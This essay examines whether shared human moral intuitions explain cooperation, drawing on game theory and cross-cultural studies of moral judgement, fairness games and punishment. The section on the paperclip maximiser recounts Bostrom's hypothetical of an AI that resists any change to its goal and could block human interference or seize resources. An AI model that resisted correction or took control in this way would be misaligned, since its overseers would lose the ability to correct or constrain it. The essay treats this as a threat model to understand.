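# Shared human moral intuitions as a basis for cooperation, and their limits with agents whose values are very different

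## The question and the terms it needs

Strangers can often trade safely because each thinks cheating is wrong and expects the other to think so too. One common account of human cooperation starts from this fact. People everywhere seem to approve of returned favours and get angry at cheats, and these shared reactions let them deal with one another without constant policing. The account leaves open how much people share, and what would remain of cooperation if the other party shared none of it.

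Two strangers have agreed to swap salt for cloth. They will hand over closed crates at the same moment and never meet again, and either could hand over an empty one. Both hand over full crates, because cheating feels wrong to each of them and each believes the other is a decent person. The case changes if the cloth merchant is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It might know that people consider an empty crate a cheat, and it might predict the salt merchant's anger in detail. But honesty is not among its goals, so the salt merchant no longer has her original reason to trust her partner, though she may have others.

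### Moral intuition and cooperation

A moral intuition is a judgement that something is right or wrong which comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Psychologists and philosophers differ on the details of this definition. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, describes a moral judgement that appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. His opening example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people who hear it say at once that the pair did wrong. They then look for reasons, find that the details of the story rule them out, and keep the judgement anyway.

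In *Moral Intuition*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2013) defines an intuition more loosely, as a moral judgement that a person does not infer from other beliefs. It need not be quick, since a complicated case can take time to absorb. Upbringing, religion or even moral theory may have shaped it, and it may be mistaken. This looser definition suits questions about cooperation better, because it matters very little whether a merchant's dislike of cheating forms in a quarter of a second or came from her grandmother. On either definition, an intuition is only a judgement, and people sometimes cheat even though they think it is wrong.

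Cooperation means acting so that all parties do better than if each had pursued its own best move alone. The definition deliberately leaves out motives, so two merchants who send full crates because each fears for his reputation are cooperating just as much as two who do it from honesty. If the definition required goodwill, it would settle in advance that agents without goodwill cannot cooperate.

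### Three kinds of common ground

To say that two parties "share a morality" can mean several things, and the parties may have one of them without the rest.

Agents share values when they want the same things for their own sake. Sharing values in this sense can make them enemies. For example, two collectors might both love a one-of-a-kind violin and want it for its own sake. One thinks lies and sabotage are part of the fun of an auction and the other thinks bidders must play fair, so they accept no common rules. Neither would share the violin or take money to give it up, so no arrangement leaves both better off.

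Two parties share norms when they accept the same rules of conduct, whatever each of them wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Suppose a gambler finds a wallet that a monk has dropped. The gambler wants the money for the races and the monk wants it for a chapel roof, so their interests conflict. They share only the rule that finders must return what they find, and the gambler follows it by returning the wallet.

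Parties share an interest when each gains from the same arrangement, whatever their values and norms. For example, a beekeeper wants honey and his neighbour wants apples. Their sects disagree about almost every rule of conduct, including whether a promise to an unbeliever binds, but the hives and the orchard still do well side by side. Neither man has to trust the other's word, because moving the hives or felling the trees would hurt whoever did it.

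Two merchants who both find cheating wrong share at least one norm, and each accepts it because of their moral intuitions. Other norms need no moral intuition behind them, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A paperclip maximiser has alien values, meaning final goals that owe little or nothing to human moral intuitions. A person and the maximiser therefore want different things for their own sake, but this leaves open whether they could accept a common rule or both gain from the same arrangement, as the beekeeper and his neighbour do.

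### Two games

The beekeeper's case is easy because neither side can gain by cheating. The merchants' case is harder. Suppose each merchant values her own goods at 2 and the other's at 3. If both deliver, each ends up with goods worth 3. If both keep their goods, each has 2. If one sends an empty crate and receives a full one, she has both lots, worth 5, and the merchant she betrays has nothing.

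| | Second merchant delivers | Second merchant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First merchant delivers | 3 each | first gets 0, second gets 5 |
| First merchant keeps | first gets 5, second gets 0 | 2 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried such a game on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor. The entry also describes two people swapping caps, a version with the same structure as the merchants' trade. It says that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma.

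A merchant does better by defecting, which here means keeping her goods, whatever the other merchant does. If the other delivers, she gets 5 by keeping and 3 by delivering. If the other keeps, she gets 2 by keeping and 0 by delivering. A merchant who cares only about these numbers therefore keeps her goods, and she doesn't need to predict the other's choice or know the other's payoffs. When both reason this way, each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had delivered.

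The merchants' trust in each other cannot be what produces the trade in the opening example, because a merchant who is certain that her partner is honest knows that an empty crate will bring her 5. Her own dislike of cheating must be part of the reason she trades honestly, since it makes the 5 worth less to her than it looks.

The argument also doesn't assume that the players are selfish. The numbers rank the outcomes by whatever each player cares about. Two selfless players could face the same table if one were buying medicine for a hospital and the other books for a school. The inequalities compare only each player's own scores, so the table could also apply to a player whose score is a count of paperclips.

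A stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the other then goes hungry. The merchants' trade becomes a stag hunt if something lowers the lone cheat's payoff from 5 to 2. A fine would do this, and so would guilt felt only after cheating someone who dealt fairly. Keeping then yields 2 whatever the other merchant does, while delivering yields 3 if the other delivers and 0 if the other keeps.

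Both outcomes are now stable, because a merchant gains nothing by cheating if she expects the other to deliver, or by delivering if she expects the other to keep. If the other delivers with probability *p*, delivering is worth 3*p* on average and keeping is worth 2, so she should deliver only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is one half, delivering is worth only 1.5, and she does better to keep her goods. Two merchants with good consciences can therefore both send empty crates because neither is sure enough that the other will deliver. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and a question of trust.

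Cooperation needs a conscience on both sides. Suppose the salt merchant would feel the loss of 3 and the cloth merchant would not. The cloth merchant still does best by keeping the cloth, whatever the salt merchant does. The salt merchant can work this out, and since delivering to a cheat would leave her with 0, she keeps her goods too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this one-sided case as a separate dilemma. Unlike in the ordinary dilemma, the conscientious player has to know how her partner ranks the outcomes and that the partner is rational.

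All of this concerns a single meeting with no court, no reputation and no second deal.

### Where the paperclip maximiser comes from

The example became known through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) lists ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other inventions. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom illustrates this first with a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. His second illustration is a superintelligence whose sole goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist every attempt to alter that goal. Both illustrate that the goals could be almost anything, though people tend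 to remember the second and forget the first.

The maximiser is an illustration of a possibility, not a prediction. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, from the wiki of an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, explains that paperclips serve as the example because nobody is likely to build such a thing and because the goal carries so little emotional charge. Bostrom returns to the maximiser later in his paper as something a well-meaning team could produce by making a big mistake in designing a goal system, but he gives no probability for this.

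There is some disagreement about what the example was for. Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* credits the first mention to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from outside, not an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. The difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the mistake, but much less to the salt merchant, who faces the same partner either way.

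Two other features of Bostrom's picture are separate from the paperclip goal. First, he argues that an agent with one clear top goal will not willingly trade it for another, since the change would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. If he is right, nobody can count on persuading the maximiser to change its goal. He grants that the argument may not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal, and it may not apply to an AI with similarly mixed motives. Second, he supposes that the first superintelligence might be strong enough to block any interference. That strength matters because a maximiser about as powerful as a merchant has to deal with somebody to get its wire, while a strong enough one can simply take it.

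### The argument in four premises

The worry about such agents comes down to an argument.

1. People can cooperate because they share moral intuitions.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee those intuitions.
3. An advanced AI may lack them.
4. An agent that lacks them has no reason to cooperate with us.

It follows that an advanced AI may have no reason to cooperate with us.

David Hume held an earlier version of the second premise. As Haidt retells him, a person can work out by reasoning that an action will kill many innocent people, but this gives them no reason to avoid it unless they care about those people. A related modern claim is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The paperclip maximiser illustrates the premise but does not prove it. Bostrom says that such a mind seems "perfectly possible", but people who think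 a sufficiently clever agent would see that cheating is wrong, and would act on that, will disagree. He allows that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, in so far as ethics has answers that reasoning can reach, but he still treats its motives as up to its designers.

The third premise is about AI systems that people might really build, and it could be false even if the second is true. Intelligence might not guarantee any human morality, but the way people build these systems might still pass on much of it. "Lack" could also mean either that an AI can't tell what people would call cheating, or that it can tell but is unmoved. The maximiser in the opening example can tell but is unmoved, and the argument needs only this second kind of lack.

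"No reason" in the fourth premise is a strong claim. An agent without moral intuitions has no moral reason to send a full crate, or at least none that motivates it, but it might still have another reason, such as getting more paperclips.

The first premise is the main problem, since its "because" implies both that shared intuitions are enough for cooperation and that cooperation needs them. The stag hunt gives some reason to doubt the first claim, since two honest merchants who doubt each other both stay at home. Haidt, who gives intuition the main role in moral judgement, also cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which people who followed their moral intuitions often produced poor or even disastrous results in public policy and public health. If shared intuitions are not enough among people, then giving an AI human intuitions would not by itself make it a safe partner.

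The fourth premise depends on the claim that cooperation needs shared intuitions. If they are only one good route to cooperation, an agent without them may still be able to take another. The beekeeper and his neighbour already get along without a shared morality, but neither would gain by cheating. A defender of the argument can accept this case and say that shared intuitions become necessary only when an agent could get the 5 by cheating.

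## How far people's moral intuitions agree

The claim that people cooperate because they share moral intuitions assumes that they share them. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral rule had been held in contempt in some society. David Hume wrote in 1751 that people in all nations and all ages had admired qualities such as justice, courage and fidelity. Neither philosopher counted how many societies accepted a given rule or admired a given quality.

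### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) side with Hume and offer a theory of why he should be right, which they call morality as cooperation. They argue that moral rules solve problems that keep coming up when people live together. Some of these solutions evolved as instincts, and people invented others as customs and institutions.

Game theorists distinguish several problems of cooperation, so Curry and colleagues expect several kinds of morality. When merchants trade, it helps if people approve of those who return favours and pay debts. But a rule about paying debts doesn't help two hunters who reach the same carcass at the same moment and must divide the meat without a fight.

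The theory covers seven kinds of behaviour. The last column gives the number of societies, out of 60, in which Curry and colleagues found at least one passage approving of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it helps people to do | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | raise and protect their relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | act together when everyone gains from it | 44 |
| Reciprocating | exchange favours without losing out to free riders | 43 |
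| Being brave | settle a contest by showing strength | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | settle a contest by giving way | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | share what both sides want | 9 |
| Respecting property | leave a thing with whoever already has it | 54 |

They predict that people in every society will see all seven behaviours as morally good. The one exception is that a behaviour can count as bad when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as loyalty among bank robbers does.

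### The test on 60 societies

The evidence comes from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and could work in the local language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs that archivists had indexed under ethics or norms, or that they found by searching for related headings and keywords.

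Two of the study's authors read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They found 962 usable judgements in 761 paragraphs, and all but one were favourable. The exception was from Chuuk in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

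The figure of 961 out of 962 counts passages in which an ethnographer happened to record approval or disapproval, so it does not measure the share of people, or even of societies, that agree. The average society had passages on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Thin records probably explain much of this gap, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have passages on more of the seven.

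The evidence is weakest for fair division, which is covered by only 17 paragraphs from nine societies. Even if a quarter of the world's societies disapproved of it, nine societies picked at random would all approve about one time in thirteen.

### Could the coders have found disagreement?

The coders could record a passage as disapproving of a behaviour, and once they did. They never disagreed about whether a passage was approving or disapproving, only about whether it expressed a moral judgement on the behaviour at all. But some of their rules made it easier to find agreement between societies. A passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as approval. Fairness included both equal shares and shares according to effort, so a society that divides a harvest equally could count as agreeing with one that divides it by effort. Respect for property included a ban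 on stealing from one's own group, so a society that raids its neighbours could count as agreeing with one that condemns all theft.

The exception for larger cooperation is also a problem. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk passage by saying that respect for dominance overrode respect for property. They may be right, but a determined defender could probably explain most counter-examples in a similar way.

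In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory. He has utilitarian friends who deny that relatives have any special moral claim on us, and there are anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such views and found none, which suggests that they are rare. This is a fair answer about societies but a weaker one about individuals, because ethnographers summarizing what a people values tend to leave out the members who disagree.

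Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the test to 256 societies by using software to count words. They built a dictionary for each of the seven values, with entries such as "clan" for family and "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs that archivists had indexed under ethics. They then used paragraphs already coded by hand to measure how well the word counts predicted a human coder's decision. According to these predictions, most of the seven values appear in most of the societies. The share of societies ranges from 47 per cent for fairness to 90 per cent for group loyalty.

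Those percentages are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. In the original 60 societies, human coders found fairness in 15 per cent, while the software predicted it in 58 per cent. For family values, human coders had marked 138 paragraphs, while the software picked out 579, of which only 110 were correct. Because moral words are about as common in the new societies as in the original 60, Alfano and colleagues infer that the software overestimates by about as much in both, and that the true rates are therefore about the same. This is plausible, but it assumes that the words go with moral approval equally often in both sets of records.

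A more basic limit is that a word count gives the same score to a passage praising family loyalty as to one condemning it. The larger test therefore can't confirm the smaller test's main finding, which was about approval, but it does show that moral talk about these subjects appears in every region. The two tests also aren't independent, since Curry worked on both and both use the same archive.

### The same order in 42 countries

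Ethnographies mostly record the rules a community professes, which may differ from its members' intuitive judgements. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked people directly. They posted three versions of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy, on a popular website and collected answers from 70,000 visitors in ten languages.

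In each version a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In the Switch case he can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Loop case the side track leads back to the five, and the car stops only because it hits the one person standing there. In the Footbridge case he has to push a large man off a bridge into the car's path.

On average across countries, 81 per cent of people chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

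This fits the idea of a universal moral grammar, which scholars such as John Mikhail have developed by analogy with language. People can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and some linguists think this ability is partly innate. People may also judge harms by rules they could not state. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, found three such rules among both Russian and Western participants. People judged it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, worse to act than to let harm happen, and worse to cause harm by physical contact than without it. The rules about means and contact together predict the order that Awad and colleagues found. In Switch, the death is a side effect and nobody touches the victim. In Loop, the death is arguably a means, though many people find it hard to say.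 In Footbridge, it is clearly a means, and the bystander has to use his hands.

Approval rates differed considerably between countries. Americans were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person for five, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing in the East. Asian countries also differed a good deal from one another. The gap in approval between the Switch and Loop dilemmas was small and similar in all countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied from country to country.

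Awad and colleagues also found that people approved of the sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to make new friends and leave old ones (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). This may be because people tend to distrust someone who would make the sacrifice, and losing a friend's trust is worse when friends are hard to replace. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

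The shared order is a modest kind of agreement, because two people can rank the cases the same way and still disagree about what to do. Every country placed the case of pushing the man last, yet people were split almost evenly over whether to push him, with the average at 51 per cent. The participants were also rather alike. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave personal details, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73 per cent had been to college. All of them had found a website about moral dilemmas, which few people in the societies that ethnographers usually study would have done.

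### Where intentions count for less

For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in eight small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, one rural Western community, and Los Angeles. Each person heard short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, and in others it was an accident, such as mistaking the bag for one's own. A third set left out intent and gave the person either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. The listeners then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

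With all ten societies taken together, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. But this effect of intent was largest in the two Western communities, and it was not significant overall in two of the others, Yasawa and the Himba. The societies differed most over theft. People in Los Angeles judged someone who took the wrong bag by mistake much less harshly than a thief, while in some of the small communities whether it was a mistake made little or no difference.

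The study included only about 32 people per society, so finding no significant effect of intent in one society is weak evidence that intent does not matter there at all. The evidence that societies differ from one another is stronger. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take a person's reasons into account in some way but differ over which reasons excuse which acts. People in virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused someone who struck an attacker, or who struck a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles considered insanity a good excuse, while people in Yasawa did not consider it an excuse at all.

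A defender of moral grammar can accept this variation, because human languages also differ within limits. Arutyunova and colleagues say that a universal capacity need not appear the same way everywhere. But the claim is then about a shared capacity to weigh intentions, and two trading partners need more specific agreement. If one loses the other's salt in a flood, it matters a lot whether both think an accident excuses her.

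No society in these interviews judged the attacker more leniently for sincerely believing that it was right to hit a weak person to toughen him up. People who follow a different moral code apparently can't expect much allowance for it.

### Rival lists

Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list of shared moral concerns. The best-known alternative to Curry's list is moral foundations theory, which Haidt and his colleagues developed. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, lists its five universal concerns as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness. The list has since changed, and Atari and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, wrote questions for six foundations and tested them on 840 people in the United States and India. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised,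 rich and democratic, a description that fits most of the people psychologists study.

Curry and colleagues object that the five foundations leave out family, reciprocity, bravery and property. They also say that care is too vague to be a separate kind of morality, and that purity has no clear connection with cooperation. They think disgust becomes a moral matter only when it helps with a problem between people, such as the spread of disease.

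Curry and colleagues' theory that moral rules serve cooperation looks weakest on purity. Bloom points out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he doubts that someone outraged at a man for having sex with a pig is upset about his poor cooperation. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, mention the Indian rule against killing cows, which they say people have kept even when it meant starving. Curry and colleagues reply that such rules may serve cooperation, for example by marking who belongs to the group. This is still a hypothesis, and they admit that researchers understand sexual morality poorly.

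Group loyalty, respect for authority and some form of fairness appear on both lists, so the disagreement is mostly about what else to include. That disagreement does show how much the findings depend on the list a researcher starts with. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* objects that psychologists in general use their theories to look for common patterns, and so pay less attention to moral ideas particular to one place. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes an attempt to start instead from traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

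### Agreement on content, weight and scope

Calling a moral value universal could mean that people agree on its content, its weight or its scope. They agree on its content if they all think the behaviour it calls for is good, or that the opposite is bad. They agree on its weight if they rank it the same way against other values, and on its scope if they think they owe it to the same people. Suppose a cloth merchant has promised her cloth to a salt merchant, and both believe in keeping promises. She might still keep the cloth because her brother needs it for his wedding and she puts family first, which is a disagreement about weight. Or she might think promises bind her only towards people of her own faith, which is a disagreement about scope.

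The ethnographic evidence shows which values people held, but Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held the seven values or what they did when two of them clashed. They had the impression from the records that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first, and that some peoples felt bound to take revenge where others put the peace of the group first. People within a single tradition can also disagree about such clashes. The philosopher David Wong, another of the commentators, recalls Confucius saying that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

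People in different societies do seem to agree on the relative weight of some moral concerns. In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues list an older survey in which people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated the seriousness of various offences. Respondents generally agreed on how the offences ranked and how much punishment they deserved. Agreeing that one crime is worse than another is probably easier than agreeing on what to do when two duties conflict.

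A more troubling difference is in whom moral rules protect. Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages their software had picked out and found several in which people admired theft, often from outsiders. One writer reports that the Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. On the island of Wogeo, relatives treated it as a good joke when their boys stole vegetables from another village. These peoples may still condemn stealing from neighbours but think they owe strangers less. Nearly all of the 60 societies had property rights, but they also differed over who could own things and what they could own, which in some places included other people.

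People's shared moral intuitions are mostly about which things count, such as family, loyalty, returned favours and property. They agree much less about how much each one counts, or for whom. That is a lot more agreement than Locke would have expected, but it is lacking where the merchants need it, because they are strangers who will never meet again. Curry and colleagues found that duties to family, group and superiors came up fairly often in the records, while returning favours and dividing things fairly came up less. They suspect this is partly because people in these societies dealt with relatives and neighbours more than with passing strangers of equal standing.

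## What shared intuitions do for cooperation, and where they fail

Even loose agreement about right and wrong can help people cooperate in three ways. Moral intuitions change what people want, so cheating looks less attractive. They help people know which of several fair-looking deals to expect. And they make people angry enough at cheats to punish them, even when they lose by doing so.

### Sympathy and guilt

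As before, the merchants get 3 each if both deliver and 2 each if both keep their goods. If only one delivers, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other does, a merchant who delivers lowers her own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3.

Suppose the salt merchant sympathizes with the cloth merchant and gives the cloth merchant's payoff a weight *w*, where 1 would mean caring about it as much as her own. If the cloth merchant delivers, the salt merchant values delivering at 3 + 3*w* and keeping at 5. If the cloth merchant keeps, the salt merchant values delivering at 5*w* and keeping at 2 + 2*w*. In both cases she prefers to deliver when *w* is above two thirds.

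A merchant who feels so much sympathy for a stranger that she thinks the stranger's gain outweighs her loss delivers her salt no matter what she expects the stranger to do. She needs no trust, but a cheat can take her salt again and again, and she won't regret it. Only the cheat ends up with more goods, so this isn't cooperation in the sense of both sides doing better.

Guilt works differently. Suppose the salt merchant has no special sympathy but would feel guilt worth *g* if she cheated someone who had dealt fairly with her. Cheating a fair dealer then brings her 5 − *g*. If the cloth merchant delivers with probability *p*, delivering is worth 3*p* to her and keeping is worth (5 − *g*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so delivering is better when *p* is above 2/*g*. Guilt worth 3 gives the stag hunt described earlier, in which she must be at least two thirds sure that the cloth merchant will deliver. Guilt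 worth 4 lowers this to one half, and guilt worth 10 to one fifth. If her guilt is worth less than 2, she keeps her salt even when she is certain that the cloth merchant will deliver.

Two thirds comes up both times by coincidence. For sympathy, it is how much she must care about the other merchant, and for guilt, it is how confident she must be in her.

The merchants therefore have to share the intuition and know that they share it. Doubt on one side is enough to stop the trade. If the salt merchant isn't sure enough of the cloth merchant's conscience, she keeps her salt. If the cloth merchant guesses this, she keeps her cloth, even though she never doubted the salt merchant's conscience.

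Many real people seem to behave more like the guilty merchant than the sympathetic one. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), review experiments in which people give more to a shared project when they expect others to give more. This makes cooperation fragile. In their illustration, people who expect the others to give 80 per cent of their money give about 50 per cent themselves. When they see the lower average, they expect 50 per cent next time and give about 30. In theory, a small minority who never give anything can bring contributions down to zero, even if a clear majority would willingly give if others did.

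### Faces and promises

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) how one merchant could tell that the other has a conscience. Feelings such as guilt and sympathy show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. If a person would feel bad about breaking a promise, it therefore tends to show, and others can believe her when she makes one. Her conscience stops her from taking the 5, but because of it people offer her trades they would never offer a known cheat.

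A sincere look helps the salt merchant only if honest cloth merchants show it sufficiently more often than cheats do. Suppose half of all cloth merchants would deliver and half would cheat. Without further information, she has only a 50 per cent chance of an honest partner, so she stays at home. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the honest merchants look sincere when they promise, and so do 30 per cent of the cheats. Three quarters of the merchants who look sincere are then honest, which is enough for her. But if the cheats practise until 45 per cent of them look sincere, the share falls to two thirds, the minimum she needs. If they improve any further, she stays at home even when her partner looks sincere.

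### Which fair deal to expect

People who all want to be fair can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose two men go fishing and catch 100 fish. One owns the boat and the other did most of the rowing. An even split seems fair, but so does giving 60 to the owner for the use of his boat, or 60 to the rower for his work. Each man names his share, and if the two claims add up to more than 100, they quarrel until the fish rot. Any pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is stable, because neither man gains by changing his claim alone. But if each man follows the idea of fairness that favors him, both claim 60 and neither gets any fish.

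The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that our sense of fairness evolved to help people coordinate. Everyday life is full of games with many stable outcomes, and a shared sense of fairness leads everyone to expect the same one. It can do this without making anyone less selfish. On this account, fairness resembles a convention, like driving on the left, that each person follows because they expect others to follow it.

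A convention has to be specific to be useful. The general approval of fairness found in ethnographic records would not help fishermen who need a local rule about boats and rowing.

### The ultimatum game in fifteen societies

Economists use the ultimatum game to study what people expect and what they will tolerate. A proposer gets a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. But university students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

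Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, gardeners, herders and small farmers. Most players did not know who their partner was, they played only once, and the stakes were worth a day's wages or more. Their fuller account, *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, covers 564 pairs. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Proposers did not commonly offer the least they could in any of the societies.

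| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The researchers think that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled and acted accordingly. Aché hunters often leave their catch at the edge of camp and claim to have caught nothing, and the others find it and share it out carefully. Aché proposers made generous offers although nobody refused any. The Hadza also share meat, but many hunters do it reluctantly, because they fear gossip and ostracism. Their offers were low, and responders often refused them. Among the Au and the Gnau, responders refused offers above half about as often as offers below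 half. In those societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, so people often refuse such gifts.

These results fit Binmore's idea that fairness depends on local convention. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15 per cent, and Machiguenga responders nearly always accepted low offers. Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less, so a Machiguenga proposer would probably do badly among them. But players from the same society did not always agree on a figure either. Among the Gnau, responders rejected two offers in five, leaving both players with nothing.

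Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working together. In the 2001 analysis, these two factors explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups, while a person's sex, age or wealth explained almost nothing. But the sample included fewer than twenty groups, and the researchers themselves ranked the groups on both factors.

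Proposers might share only because they fear refusal, rather than out of any concern for fairness. The researchers tested this in three societies with the dictator game, in which the other player has to take whatever the proposer gives. The Orma gave 31 per cent of the stake on average, the Hadza 20 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent, which is between 60 and 86 per cent of what proposers in the same societies offered in the ultimatum game. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain some of the amount offered, but less than half.

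Low offers are also poor evidence of weak morals. An Evonomics article points out that the games measure how people treat unknown partners when money is involved, a situation where market norms apply. Someone who keeps most of the money may be putting family and friends first.

### Paying to punish

A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer, giving up some money to make the proposer lose more. People do similar things outside the laboratory. During the oil crisis of 1979, American drivers got into fistfights with people who jumped the queue for petrol, and someone shot and killed a queue-jumper. The drivers were unlikely to meet again, so it is hard to explain the violence as an attempt to get better treatment from the same people in future.

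That is how Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, introduce their test of whether such anger helps people cooperate. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. A student could keep the tokens or put them into a shared project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Each token a student put in left her 0.6 tokens worse off and gave the other three a total of 1.2, so a selfish player would put in nothing.

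Everyone played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment. In the version with punishment, the students saw what each group member had given, without names, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10 per cent. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. A selfish player would never pay to punish someone in a group she would not meet again, and if everyone were selfish, the option would change nothing.

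Students gave much more with punishment than without it. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round, students gave an average of 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. When the groups stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0. The gap in the reshuffled groups had widened by the last round, when students gave 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it.

Fear of the others' anger seems to explain much of the rise in contributions. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had been punished. The students were right to expect punishment, since in the fixed groups someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Fehr and Gächter also found that free riding made the cooperators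 angry, and angrier the further a free rider fell below what the group usually gave.

The same experiment shows that people can agree that free riding is wrong without knowing what to expect from each other. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of students in the fixed groups gave all 20 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, contributions were spread over the whole range, and only 14 per cent of students gave the most common amount, 15 tokens. Students in both kinds of group punished low contributors, but only those who stayed together settled on a common standard. Playing repeatedly with the same people may have helped the fixed groups in other ways too.

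People also punish on behalf of others. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a game in which one player has 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has none. A third player has 50 units and can spend them to punish the first player, who loses three units for each one spent. When the first player gave less than half, 55 per cent of third players chose to punish.

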